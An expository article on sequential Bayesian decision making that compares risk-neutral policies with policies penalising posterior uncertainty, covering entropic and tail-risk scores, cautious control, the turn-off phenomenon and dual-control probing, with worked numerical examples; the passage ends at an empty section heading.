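# Penalising posterior uncertainty in sequential Bayesian decisions: conservative and risk-neutral policies compared

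## Deciding while learning: the Bayesian setting

Sequential Bayesian decision making is the theory of how to act repeatedly while still learning what one's actions do. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug, reads the patient's blood sugar a month later and prescribes again. A seller posts a price, counts the sales and posts a new one. The decision maker holds a probability distribution over whatever is unknown, updates it after every result, and uses it to choose the next action. The usual aim is to maximise expected total reward, but some decision makers want more protection and subtract a penalty that grows with how uncertain their current beliefs are. This penalty has the most effect at the start, when data are scarce, and the early choices also determine much of the data available to learn from later. The penalty can prevent a serious mistake, but it can also keep the decision maker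 from finding out that the option she feared was the better one.

In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, a RAND Corporation paper revised in 1959, Bellman and Kalaba described control problems in engineering, economics and biology where the controller may start with anything from full knowledge to complete ignorance of the underlying process, and may learn more as the process runs. Economists, statisticians and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions from experience) have since developed their own versions of these problems, mostly using the same basic mathematics.

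### Prior, posterior and a normal model

Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before any data arrive. It also requires a model of how likely each result is under each possible value of that quantity. After each result, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the result under that value, then rescales the products to sum to one. The new distribution, called the posterior, serves as the prior for the next result.

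The normal distribution gives the simplest case. Reyes and Powell (2020), in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation*, use it to describe a doctor's beliefs about diabetes drugs, where roughly 30 percent of patients respond poorly to the most popular one. Let θ be the average fall in blood sugar that a certain drug would produce in this patient. The doctor's prior for θ is normal with mean m₀ and variance s₀². Each monthly reading equals θ plus random noise with variance v², which the doctor knows. The updating rule is easiest to state in terms of precision, which is one over the variance: the precision of the belief and the precision of each reading simply add up. After n readings with average ȳ, the posterior is again normal, with

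variance sₙ² = 1/(1/s₀² + n/v²)

mean mₙ = sₙ² × (m₀/s₀² + nȳ/v²).

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the data, and the weight shifts toward the data as n grows. Suppose the doctor expects a fall of 20 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and single readings scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 20. The prior then carries as much weight as v²/s₀² = 4 readings. One reading lowers the posterior standard deviation from 10 to 8.9, four lower it to 7.1, sixteen to 4.5 and a hundred to 2.0. Each extra reading reduces it by less, so the first four lower it by 2.9 units but four more after the sixteenth lower it by only 0.4.

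In this model, the variance depends on the number of readings, n, but not on their values, so the doctor can work out in advance how unsure she will be after any number of trials, though not what she will then believe. The count n includes only readings on this drug. If beliefs about different drugs are independent, a month on one drug leaves the posterior for every other drug unchanged. Reyes and Powell say that the model in this bare form has never fitted a problem they worked on. In practice, a result for one drug usually gives some information about chemically related drugs, but what the doctor learns still depends on what she prescribes.

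### Posterior uncertainty and outcome noise

The doctor cannot predict next month's reading because she does not know θ and because readings scatter even for a fixed θ. The spread of the posterior for θ is posterior uncertainty, often called epistemic uncertainty. The scatter that would remain if θ were known is outcome noise, or aleatoric uncertainty.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of an automated taxi service. Each morning, the navigation system starts with no information about which roads are busy that day. This uncertainty shrinks as the taxis drive. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings also make journey times vary, and this variation remains even when the day's traffic is well known. The direct route through the centre may be fastest on average but occasionally very slow, when heavy traffic and a run of red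 lights coincide. A passenger who is late for a train has no reason to care which caused the delay, but the distinction matters for planning because further driving can reduce only the uncertainty about traffic.

In the normal model, the variance of the next reading is the sum of the two parts, sₙ² + v². With the doctor's numbers, this is 100 + 400 before any data and about 4 + 400 after a hundred readings, so by then nearly all the remaining variance comes from noise.

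Textbooks often define posterior uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) points out that whether more data would remove it depends on which data are collected. In its example, a hidden fair coin determines the label of every case of one type, while all the data come from cases of another type whose labels are unrelated to the coin. No amount of such data reveals anything about the coin, but a single case of the first type would reveal how it landed. This matters more in sequential problems than in ordinary statistics, because the decision maker's own actions determine which data are collected. If the taxis never take the bridge, a year of driving does nothing to reduce the system's uncertainty about it.

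### The posterior as part of the state

Most of the theory describes a sequential problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the decision maker takes an action a and collects a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. If those probabilities are known, s contains everything relevant to the next choice; otherwise, past observations matter too. For example, two doctors with the same patient in the same condition may rightly prescribe different drugs if one has fifty earlier readings and the other has none.

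The remedy is to make the posterior part of the state. Reyes and Powell accordingly separate the physical state, such as which catalyst is loaded in the machine, from the knowledge state, which is the whole distribution of belief and not only the best estimate. Write b for the posterior and γ for the discount factor, a number below one that sets how much next period's reward counts relative to this period's. The best achievable value then satisfies a Bellman equation, given in this form in Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

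V(s, b) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) },

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The probability P(s′ | s, b, a) is an average over all the candidate models of the world, each weighted by its probability under b. The new posterior b′ is what Bayes' rule yields from b once the decision maker has taken action a and seen s′. If the reward itself depends on the unknown, as it does for the doctor, its expected value under b takes the place of R(s, a).

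Researchers call a decision problem in this form a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) explains that the posterior can be a table of counts when there are finitely many states. Suppose an action taken in some state has a count of 3 for one successor and 1 for another. The predicted probability of the first successor is then 3/4, and if it occurs again, its count becomes 4 and the prediction becomes 4/5. The transition probabilities of the enlarged problem are therefore known, although those of the original problem are not. Learning becomes a kind of movement through a larger state space, and ordinary planning theory applies.

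The risk-neutral Bayesian policy takes the maximising action in this equation at every physical state and posterior. The equation has no separate bonus for information, so a sharper posterior counts only through V(s′, b′), by permitting better decisions later. The policy is optimal only relative to the prior. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) note in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that someone who knew the true model could always do at least as well on average. The two would tie if, for instance, the prior put all its weight on the true model.

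The policy is hard to compute. With five physical states, any of which can follow any other, there are 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) possible ten-step histories, even without counting the choice of actions. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto called the general problem intractable but identified bandit problems, where the decision maker repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs, as a class that can be solved fairly efficiently. For other problems, people approximate the policy, and the quality of the approximation makes a large difference. On one standard test, a ten-by-ten grid, Guez and colleagues' planner earned 32.7 on average, while three earlier Bayesian methods earned between 10 and 22. A penalised policy reported to beat "the Bayesian policy" may therefore have beaten only a poor approximation to it.

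### Myopic and forward-looking choice

A myopic policy maximises only the expected reward of the current period, though its user can still learn from past outcomes. In the myopic benchmark of *Dynamic Wholesale Pricing under Censored-Demand Learning* (2026), a manufacturer and a retailer both update their beliefs from every sale, but neither considers how today's price or order will affect what they know tomorrow.

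This omission can matter when the doctor has to choose between two drugs. The patient's present drug is known to lower blood sugar by 22 units on average. The new drug is the one described above, with a prior mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The reward is the fall in blood sugar. A myopic doctor compares 22 with 20 and stays with the present drug. By next month she has learned nothing more about the new drug, so she makes the same choice. She will never try the new drug, although she believes there is a 42 percent chance that it is better.

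A forward-looking doctor considers a one-month trial with an expected loss of 2 units. One reading would reduce the posterior variance from 100 to 80. Before the reading, the change in the posterior mean is random, with variance 100 − 80 = 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. There is a 33 percent chance that the posterior mean ends up above 22, in which case she switches. Otherwise she goes back to the old drug, having lost one month. Averaged over both cases, the option to switch is worth about 0.96 units in every later month. The expected gain from the trial therefore exceeds the expected loss if at least three months remain after it. With nine months remaining, the trial is worth about 6.6 units net, and more if she goes on learning after the first reading.

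Reyes and Powell argue that always running the experiment that currently looks best will almost always work poorly, because it gets stuck on a design that only seems best. Myopic choice can do better when the decision maker chooses only which source of information to consult. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (2017) reports that in this setting it generically catches up with the optimal plan in the long run, though the paper also gives an example in which the myopic learner consults one source forever and never learns a quantity that a sufficiently patient learner would identify.

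If the reward from an action is linear in the unknown, say c + dθ, where c and d depend on the action, then its expected value is c + dm, where m is the posterior mean. The expected value does not depend on the posterior variance, so in the patient's last month of treatment the doctor should pick the drug with the higher mean, whether the standard deviation is 1 or 100. In earlier months the spread matters only because there is something to learn. If the prior standard deviation had been 1 instead of 10, a reading would have moved the posterior mean by about 0.05 units, and a trial would have wasted 2 units. For a risk-neutral decision maker with linear rewards, a wide posterior is therefore never a reason to avoid an option, and it is sometimes a reason to try it.

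The linearity of the reward matters here, because a curved reward can make a policy cautious without any added penalty. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) includes a central bank whose loss is the square of its miss from an inflation target. Its expected loss is the square of the expected miss plus the variance of the outcome, so even a myopic bank has to consider how precisely it can predict the effect of a move.

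### Conservative and overly aggressive actions

An action is conservative if it is smaller or safer than the action that would be best if the truth were known, and overly aggressive if it is larger or riskier. The decision maker cannot make this comparison when she acts, because she does not know the truth.

Another of Kaji and colleagues' examples shows how a risk-neutral policy can err in either direction. A firm chooses the size x of an advertising campaign, sales equal α + βx plus noise, and the campaign costs x²/2. If the firm knew β, it would set x = β. A myopic firm sets x equal to its posterior mean for β, within the allowed range, so its campaign is too conservative when the estimate is too low and too aggressive when the estimate is too high. The error can persist even if the firm plans ahead and experiments on purpose. Kaji and colleagues simulated such forward-looking firms over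 1,000 periods with a true β of 1. Firms whose prior was centred on 0.5 finished with a median estimate of 0.53, and firms whose prior was centred on 1.5 finished at 1.36. Neither prior was extreme, since the true β lay exactly one standard deviation from the prior mean in both cases.

The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026), shows that the precision of the posterior for the slope β rises each period roughly by the squared distance between the current campaign and the average of past ones. A campaign of average size therefore adds nothing. As the firm's beliefs settle, its campaigns settle too and move closer to the past average, so learning slows before the firm reaches the truth. A forward-looking firm knows this and can vary its campaigns deliberately. But near a settled belief, at any fixed discount factor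 below one, further information is worth too little to sustain the variation that full learning would need. In this example, the firm's optimal policy leads to a wrong value of β with probability one under its own prior. Learning the whole truth is compatible with the best attainable long-run average reward only in the limit of infinite patience.

The risk-neutral policy is a demanding benchmark for reward, but it does not guarantee learning the truth. It may stop short of full knowledge because, under the prior, further learning would sacrifice more reward than it is expected to gain. When rewards are linear, the spread of the posterior does not in itself lower a risk-neutral decision maker's expected reward. What changes if that spread is also penalised?

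## How the penalty is written

A decision maker who penalises uncertainty scores each option below its posterior mean, and researchers write the penalty in several ways. For a normal posterior the formulas are short and closely related, but for a skewed one they can rank the same two options in opposite orders. Below, θ is an option's unknown average reward, and μ and σ are its posterior mean and standard deviation.

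### Subtracting standard deviations

The simplest score is

μ − kσ,

where the penalty strength k is zero or more. For a normal posterior this score is a quantile: θ has a 16 percent chance of lying below μ − σ and a 2.3 percent chance of lying below μ − 2σ. Because σ has the same units as the reward, k has no units, and the same k serves whether payoffs are in dollars or cents.

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply this score to public spending in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, using the standard error of each estimate as σ. They use estimates of the benefit of US social programs per dollar of net government cost. Among eight programs for people over 25, a package of employment services has the highest estimate, 1.39, but its standard error is 1.11. Medicaid coverage for single adults has an estimate of 1.16 and a standard error of 0.04. An agency with k = 0 would spend its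 whole budget on the employment services. Chernozhukov and colleagues choose k so that, with 95 percent confidence, the penalised estimates lie below the true values of all possible allocations at once. This makes k about 3.2, and the agency then puts 97 percent of the budget into Medicaid. In a straight choice between the two programs, any k above about 0.21 would favour Medicaid, because the estimate for employment services is 0.23 higher but its standard error is 1.07 higher.

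Chernozhukov and colleagues see no universal way to find the right k. They suggest asking decision makers to choose between lotteries, or between allocations that different values of k produce, and inferring k from their choices.

### The entropic score

The entropic score is

−(1/λ) log E[exp(−λθ)],

where the expectation is over the posterior and λ > 0 measures risk aversion. It is the sure payoff that someone with exponential utility would find exactly as good as the uncertain option. The term exp(−λθ) grows quickly as θ falls, so unfavourable values of θ have more influence than favourable ones. For a normal posterior the score equals μ − λσ²/2, which subtracts a multiple of the variance.

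Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2023), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Decision-Making*, replace the usual posterior expectation with this score. They work with costs, so their signs are reversed. The score approaches the posterior mean as λ approaches zero, which makes the decision maker risk-neutral, and approaches the worst value of θ in the posterior's support as λ goes to infinity.

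If the posterior is not normal, μ − λσ²/2 only approximates the entropic score. *RAPTOR* (2021), which presents a risk-aware planning method, derives it from a Taylor expansion of that score. The approximation is good when λσ is small, so a wider posterior requires a smaller λ. *Stable Policy Learning* (2026) therefore treats the mean minus a variance penalty as a local approximation to expected utility, and does not claim that it ranks arbitrary distributions correctly. The penalty also depends on the units of reward, because variance is in squared units. Switching from dollars to cents requires dividing λ by 100 to keep the same preferences.

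### The worst-tail average and the worst case

The worst-tail average, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction q of the posterior. At q = 0.2 the decision maker sorts the possible values of θ, keeps the lowest fifth of the probability and averages over it. For a normal posterior the result is

μ − σφ(Φ⁻¹(q))/q,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. This is again μ − kσ, with k set by the tail share:

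| Tail share q | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent k | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.06 | 2.67 |

A worst-case decision maker scores an option by the lowest value of θ that she considers possible. Under a normal posterior, θ has no lowest possible value, so the score is minus infinity after any number of observations. In practice she has to restrict the set of values. If she considers only values within k standard deviations of the mean, the score is μ − kσ.

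Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, warn that a badly chosen set can lead to decisions that do poorly in situations much more realistic than the worst case. They propose scores based on the posterior as a middle ground between planning for the worst case and ignoring uncertainty.

### An example with a known option

Suppose a known option yields exactly 1 in every period. A new option has posterior mean 1.2, prior standard deviation 1 and outcome noise with standard deviation 1. A risk-neutral decision maker chooses the new option immediately. One cautious decision maker subtracts 0.5σ from the mean, and another subtracts 0.5σ², the entropic penalty with λ = 1. At the start σ = 1, so both score the new option at 0.7 and choose the known one.

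Suppose observations of the new option then arrive from elsewhere, such as other people's trials, and leave the posterior mean at 1.2. After n observations, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + n).

| Observations | σ | 1.2 − 0.5σ | 1.2 − 0.5σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.996 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 1.13 |

The decision maker with the variance penalty switches after two observations, while the one with the standard-deviation penalty waits for six, because the variance shrinks roughly as 1/n and the standard deviation only as 1/√n. Two decision makers who behave identically before any data arrive can therefore differ for some time afterwards. If the prior standard deviation were 2, the variance penalty would start at 2 and the standard-deviation penalty at 1.

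Wu and colleagues find the same two rates in a much more general setting. For large n, the quantile and tail scores differ from the posterior mean by a multiple of 1/√n, and the mean-variance score by a multiple of 1/n. They note that with about 20 observations and a score set at the worst 1 percent, the penalty can outweigh the mean, so the decision maker may choose the action with the most predictable value almost regardless of how good that value is. Jaiswal and colleagues simulated a manager who must order stock before seeing demand. With few observations, raising λ beyond a certain point made her orders much more cautious, but the effect weakened as data accumulated.

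The two penalties also differ if the decision maker can divide her stake. Suppose she puts a share w into the new option and the rest into the known one. With the variance penalty, her score is 1 + 0.2w − 0.5w²σ². The gain is proportional to w and the penalty to w², so a small enough share always raises her score. Her best share is 20 percent at the start and reaches 100 percent after four observations. With the standard-deviation penalty, her score is 1 + 0.2w − 0.5wσ. Both the gain and the penalty are now proportional to w, so she puts nothing into the new option until the sixth observation, then puts in everything.

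### Penalties as pessimistic beliefs

The entropic and tail scores have a second reading, as an ordinary expected reward under a pessimistic version of the posterior. For the entropic score, Jaiswal and colleagues use a classical identity. In terms of rewards, the score equals the minimum, over all distributions Q that the posterior does not rule out, of

E_Q[θ] + (1/λ) KL(Q‖posterior).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q departs from the posterior and is zero when the two are identical. An imagined opponent chooses the decision maker's beliefs, Q, to make the option look bad, but the KL term raises the option's value as Q departs from the posterior. The opponent's best choice multiplies the posterior probability of each θ by exp(−λθ) and rescales. For a normal posterior, this lowers the mean by λσ² and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL term then adds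 back half of the reduction. In the example, with λ = 1 and σ = 1, the pessimistic mean is 0.2 and the KL term is 0.5, so the total is 0.7.

For the tail score, the opponent can change the beliefs without penalty but cannot give any value of θ more than 1/q times its posterior probability. At q = 0.2, the worst choice gives five times the usual weight to the fifth of the posterior with the lowest rewards, and no weight to the rest. The expected reward under those beliefs is the worst-tail average.

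*Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes* (Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, also relates the entropic score to a worst case over all distributions within a given KL divergence of the posterior. With a normal posterior, the lowest mean within divergence c is μ − σ√(2c). A fixed limit on divergence therefore gives μ − kσ with k = √(2c), and k = 0.5 corresponds to c = 1/8. The entropic score has no fixed limit. Its worst case balances a lower mean against the divergence needed to reach it, which gives a divergence of λ²σ²/2. In the example this is 1/2 at the start but only 1/6 after two observations. Shifting the mean of a sharp posterior by a given amount requires a larger divergence, so the worst case shifts it less. This is why the entropic penalty fades faster than kσ.

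The identity also helps with computation when the exact posterior is intractable, as it often is. Jaiswal and colleagues restrict Q to a simple family of distributions, such as the normal ones. This gives the opponent fewer pessimistic distributions to choose from, so the approximation can understate the penalty but never overstate it. They also warn against fitting a simple approximation to the posterior first and adding the penalty later, because such a fit tends to capture the posterior's main peak and may miss the region that matters for the decision.

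### An option that is never worse can score lower

A treatment with a 90 percent chance of being worth 0 and a 10 percent chance of being worth 10 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so at k = 1 it scores −2. Doing nothing scores 0, so the decision maker turns the treatment down, even though it cannot leave her worse off and may leave her much better off.

Increasing the prize lowers the score further. If the good outcome were worth 20, the mean would be 2, the standard deviation 6 and the score −4. In general, an option that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing scores x(p − k√(p(1 − p))). This is negative whenever p is below k²/(1 + k²), which is one half at k = 1 and one fifth at k = 0.5. Below that threshold, a larger prize always lowers the score, because the penalty also applies to uncertainty that comes from the chance of an unusually good outcome.

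| Score | 0 or 10 | 0 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| μ − σ | −2 | −4 |
| μ − σ²/2 | −3.5 | −16 |
| Entropic, λ = 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Worst-tail average, q = 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |

The entropic, tail and worst-case scores all avoid the error, but the tail and worst-case scores do not count the treatment's possible benefit. The worst fifth of the posterior is all zeros, so a decision maker who uses q = 0.2 is indifferent between the treatment and nothing, and would choose a sure payment of one cent over the treatment. At λ = 1, the exact entropic score is slightly positive, while its variance approximation is −3.5. At λ = 0.01, the two are nearly equal, at 0.956 and 0.955.

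A score is monotone if an option whose reward is never lower than another's never gets a lower score. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) made monotonicity one of four conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet. The other three are that adding a fixed amount to the reward raises the score by that amount, that doubling every reward doubles the score, and that two options held together score at least the sum of their separate scores. The worst-tail average meets all four. The entropic score meets the first two but fails the last two. Doubling a normally distributed reward quadruples its penalty, so two copies of an option held together score less than the sum of their separate scores. The score μ − kσ fails only monotonicity. Wu and colleagues decline to call the mean-variance formula a risk measure because it is not monotone.

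The problem cannot arise with jointly normal beliefs. If one option never yields less than another, the difference between them must be constant, because a normally distributed difference that varied would sometimes be negative. The two options then have the same σ, and the better one scores higher. Wu and colleagues also rely on a theorem that, under standard conditions, posteriors approach a normal distribution as data accumulate. The problem therefore matters most at the start, when the posterior may be badly skewed and the penalty is largest.

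### When expected utility leads to μ − kσ

Economists usually model caution with a concave utility function U, under which each further unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. Chernozhukov and colleagues give conditions under which someone who maximises expected utility chooses as if she were maximising μ − kσ. They assume that her beliefs about the value of every option are normally distributed. They also assume she can choose any mixture of options, as with shares of a budget, and that a mixture has at least the average mean of its parts and at most their average standard deviation. They prove that if U is strictly concave and meets mild technical conditions, every option that maximises her expected utility also maximises μ − kσ for some positive k. If U is linear, k is zero.

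The proof uses the fact that, under normal beliefs, expected utility depends only on μ and σ, rising with μ and falling with σ. The ratio of these two effects at the option she chooses is k, the increase in mean she would require for one more unit of standard deviation. If another option had a higher μ − kσ, she could raise her expected utility by mixing in a little of it, which contradicts her having chosen the best option.

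The argument fails if the decision maker cannot mix options. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a counterexample with three options, whose means and standard deviations are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2.5, 3). The utility function is U(x) = 1 − exp(−5x/8), so she in effect maximises μ − 5σ²/16. The scores are −0.3125, −0.25 and −0.3125, so she picks the middle option. Maximising μ − kσ cannot lead to that choice for any k, because the middle option matches or beats the first only if k is at most 1, and the third only if k is at least 1.5. If she could put half her stake in each of the other two options, she would have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of at most 2, and would prefer that to the middle option.

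Even where the theorem applies, k changes with the available options and the data, because under exponential utility it equals λ times the standard deviation of the option a person chooses. A policy that keeps k constant as data accumulate therefore does not generally represent a person with a fixed exponential utility function.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also derive a constant k from a different motive. Suppose the decision maker's loss is her regret plus a term proportional to the absolute difference between an option's estimated and true values. For a normal posterior, the expected difference is about 0.8σ, so minimising the expected loss means maximising μ minus a constant multiple of σ, with or without mixing. This motive fits someone who has to publish a forecast and loses credibility if the result is far from it. It fits less well if she cares only about the reward, since she would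 then have no reason to mind doing better than forecast.

### Charging for ignorance or for all variability

The formulas above apply to the posterior of the average reward θ. Applying them to the reward itself also penalises outcome noise. Wu and colleagues penalise only posterior uncertainty. They compute the expected cost of an action for each possible θ, then measure the risk of that expected cost under the posterior. *Bayesian Quantile-Based Portfolio Selection* (2020) takes the tail average of the portfolio's return under the posterior predictive distribution, which combines posterior uncertainty with outcome noise, so it penalises both.

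Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019, *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*) express the difference through the order in which the decision maker averages rewards and applies a concave utility function. If she applies the function to the total reward and then averages over outcomes and models, she is averse to both kinds of variation. If she first averages the reward within each model, then applies the function and averages across models, she is averse only to not knowing which model is true. They consider the second approach more relevant to learning, and give the example of self-driving cars, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from a lack of information. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also measures risk over the posterior alone, but does so inside a Bellman equation, which adds a choice between penalising the total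 reward once and applying a new penalty at every step.

In the example with the known option, the difference can be permanent. If the decision maker uses the entropic score with λ = 1 and penalises noise as well as posterior uncertainty, the new option scores 1.2 − (σ² + 1)/2. This score is 0.2 at the start. Unless she learns something that raises the mean, it never exceeds 0.7, and she keeps choosing the sure payment of 1. She may be right to do so if she dislikes fluctuating rewards that much.

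If the known option is equally noisy, with an average of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the noise lowers both options' entropic scores by the same amount. She therefore switches after two observations, as she does when only posterior uncertainty is penalised. With a penalty of half a standard deviation, she switches after one observation, instead of the six needed when only posterior uncertainty is penalised. The known option now scores 0.5, and the new one scores 0.493 at first and 0.588 after one observation. She switches sooner because standard deviations do not add as variances do. When the noise already has a standard deviation of 1, a posterior standard deviation of 1 raises the total only from 1 to 1.41.

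Over many periods, noise partly cancels, but an error about θ repeats. If the decision maker commits to the new option for ten periods, posterior uncertainty contributes 10²σ² to the variance of her total reward and independent noise contributes 10v². At the start, these are 100 and 10. Even a policy that penalises all variability is therefore mostly penalising uncertainty about θ, provided that the penalty applies to the total reward and she cannot switch options during the ten periods.

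## Caution and probing when the effect of an action is uncertain

So far the decision maker has subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from her expected reward. With a squared loss, like that of Kaji and colleagues' central bank, uncertainty about how strongly her actions work makes her cautious even without the penalty. It also gives her a reason to act more boldly, because she learns more about the effect of an action when the action is larger.

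### Caution without an added penalty

Suppose an action of size u produces the outcome

y = bu + noise,

where b, the gain, is the unknown effect of one unit of action. The decision maker wants y to equal a target y*, and her loss is (y − y*)². Her posterior for b has mean b̂ and variance σ², and the noise has variance v². Her expected loss is again the squared expected miss plus the variance of the outcome:

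(b̂u − y*)² + σ²u² + v².

The middle term is a penalty on posterior uncertainty, although she has not added one. Any error in her estimate of b affects the outcome in proportion to u, so it contributes to the variance in proportion to u². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the cautious rule:

u = b̂y*/(b̂² + σ²).

The certainty-equivalent rule treats the estimate b̂ as the true value and sets u = y*/b̂. The cautious rule multiplies this action by b̂²/(b̂² + σ²). With t = b̂/σ, the estimate divided by its standard deviation, this factor is t²/(1 + t²), which is 0.8 at t = 2 and 0.5 at t = 1. The noise variance v² appears in neither rule because u does not affect it.

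We compare three decision makers, with b̂, σ, y* and v all equal to 1. The third adds a further penalty of σ²u² to the expected loss, so she minimises (u − 1)² + 2u².

| Rule | Action | Expected loss, noise aside | Precision gained | Posterior variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cautious | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.80 |
| Cautious with extra penalty | 1/3 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 0.90 |

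The certainty-equivalent action hits the target on average, but the outcome varies so much that the expected loss is no lower than with no action. The cautious decision maker accepts an expected miss of one half and cuts the variance to a quarter. This gives the lowest expected loss possible in a single period, so an extra penalty can only raise that loss, here by about 11 percent.

The extra penalty also reduces how much she learns. One observation raises the precision of her belief about b by u²/v², so the three actions yield information in the ratio 1 to 1/4 to 1/9. The third decision maker therefore does worse than the cautious one today and starts the next period knowing less about b.

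Economists call the cautious rule the attenuation principle and credit it to Brainard (1967). In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard found that policy makers who are unsure how the economy will respond should act quite differently from those who know. Alan Blinder kept this result in mind as vice chair of the Federal Reserve and thought "a little stodginess" proper in a central bank. Jefferson (2024) quotes him in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech Jefferson gave while holding the same office. Jefferson also sees the same logic in Alan Greenspan's advice to colleagues in the late 1990s to wait one more meeting before raising interest rates.

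Brainard already recognised that the principle has limits. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, contrast it with Theil's earlier result that uncertainty about the state of the economy, rather than the effect of policy, leaves the best action unchanged. They also note that correlation between the state and the effect can reverse the advice. Suppose the outcome is a + bu + noise, where a has mean zero and covariance c with b. The best action becomes (b̂y* − c)/(b̂² + σ²). With the numbers above and c = −1.2, which requires a to have a standard deviation of at least 1.2, the best action is 1.1, above the certainty-equivalent 1. A larger action then works as a hedge, because the gain b tends to be high when the starting point a is low.

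### How caution can stop learning

The cautious rule minimises the current period's expected loss, but it takes no account of what an action will teach. After an action u, the posterior variance of b falls from σ² to

σ²v²/(v² + σ²u²).

Suppose the decision maker is much less sure of the gain, with σ = 10 and the other numbers still at 1. The cautious action is then 1/101, or about 0.01. Its expected loss is 0.99, compared with 1 for doing nothing, and the action lowers the posterior variance only from 100 to about 99. If her estimate stayed at 1, she would need about fifty periods to halve the variance. An action of 0.1 would halve it in one period, with an expected loss of 1.81. The certainty-equivalent action would cut the variance to about 1 in one period, but with an expected loss of 100.

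Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the turn-off phenomenon. As σ² grows, the cautious action approaches zero, and the variance after the action approaches the variance before it. In the limit the controller neither acts nor learns, however far the system is from its target. The myopic doctor who never tries the new drug similarly learns nothing about it, though she can only choose between whole options, not adjust the size of a trial.

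Turn-off is worse if the gain drifts. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture course for engineers, explains that a small action gives little information about the gain, so the next estimate is less certain and the next action is even smaller. In the example with σ = 10, drift that adds more than about one unit of variance per period would increase uncertainty faster than learning reduces it. Ritschel considers cautious control useful when the parameters are constant or nearly so, but generally unsuitable for systems that change over time.

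His remedies include a minimum size for the action, a ceiling on the posterior variance, and a deliberate disturbance added to the cautious action. Another is to change the loss function so that it rewards precision. One version leads to a family of rules that also covers the three decision makers in the table:

u = b̂y*/(b̂² + δσ²),

where δ is the weight on the variance term. At δ = 0 the rule is certainty-equivalent, at δ = 1 it is cautious, and at δ = 2 it includes the extra penalty. A negative δ produces an action larger than the certainty-equivalent one, for the sake of learning, though the formula breaks down if b̂² + δσ² reaches zero. At σ = 10, moving from δ = 1 to δ = 2 halves an already tiny action and cuts the information it yields to a quarter.

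However, if b̂ is zero, this formula gives an action of zero for every δ above zero, so a decision maker who has no idea whether her action raises or lowers the outcome needs another reason to act.

### Probing

Learning supplies that reason. Suppose b̂ = 0 and two periods remain. A small trial u leaves the expected miss unchanged and adds σ²u² to the expected loss. After seeing the result, she can act in whichever direction seems to work. For a small trial, this lowers next period's expected loss by about

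σ²u² × y*²/v².

The trial is therefore worthwhile if the distance to the target, y*, is larger than the standard deviation of the noise, v. If she can use the result in n later periods, the condition becomes ny*² > v². Since σ² multiplies both the loss from the trial and the gain, it does not affect whether a small trial is worthwhile.

Probing means choosing an action partly for the information it will yield. Engineers call the problem dual control, a term Feldbaum introduced in 1960–61, because the same action both steers the system and produces data about it. Klenske and Hennig point out that dual control is the same idea as Bayesian reinforcement learning, so the optimal dual controller is the risk-neutral Bayesian policy for this kind of problem.

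Even a two-period version has no closed-form solution. The second action depends on the updated estimate and variance, which both depend on the first action and its random result. Averaging over that result requires integrating ratios of polynomials whose degree rises with the horizon. Klenske and Hennig instead solved a two-period example by simulation and found that expected cost was lowest at two values of the first action, one negative and one positive, and higher at zero.

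In the table's example, with b̂ = σ = 1, probing has much less effect over two periods. Numerical integration puts the best first action at about 0.52, barely above the cautious 0.5. If the decision maker could use the first result in ten later periods, but learned nothing more during them, it would be about 0.88. A long horizon can therefore justify an action close to the certainty-equivalent one, because the decision maker accepts a larger expected loss in the first period to reduce her uncertainty rather than ignoring it.

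### When information has no value

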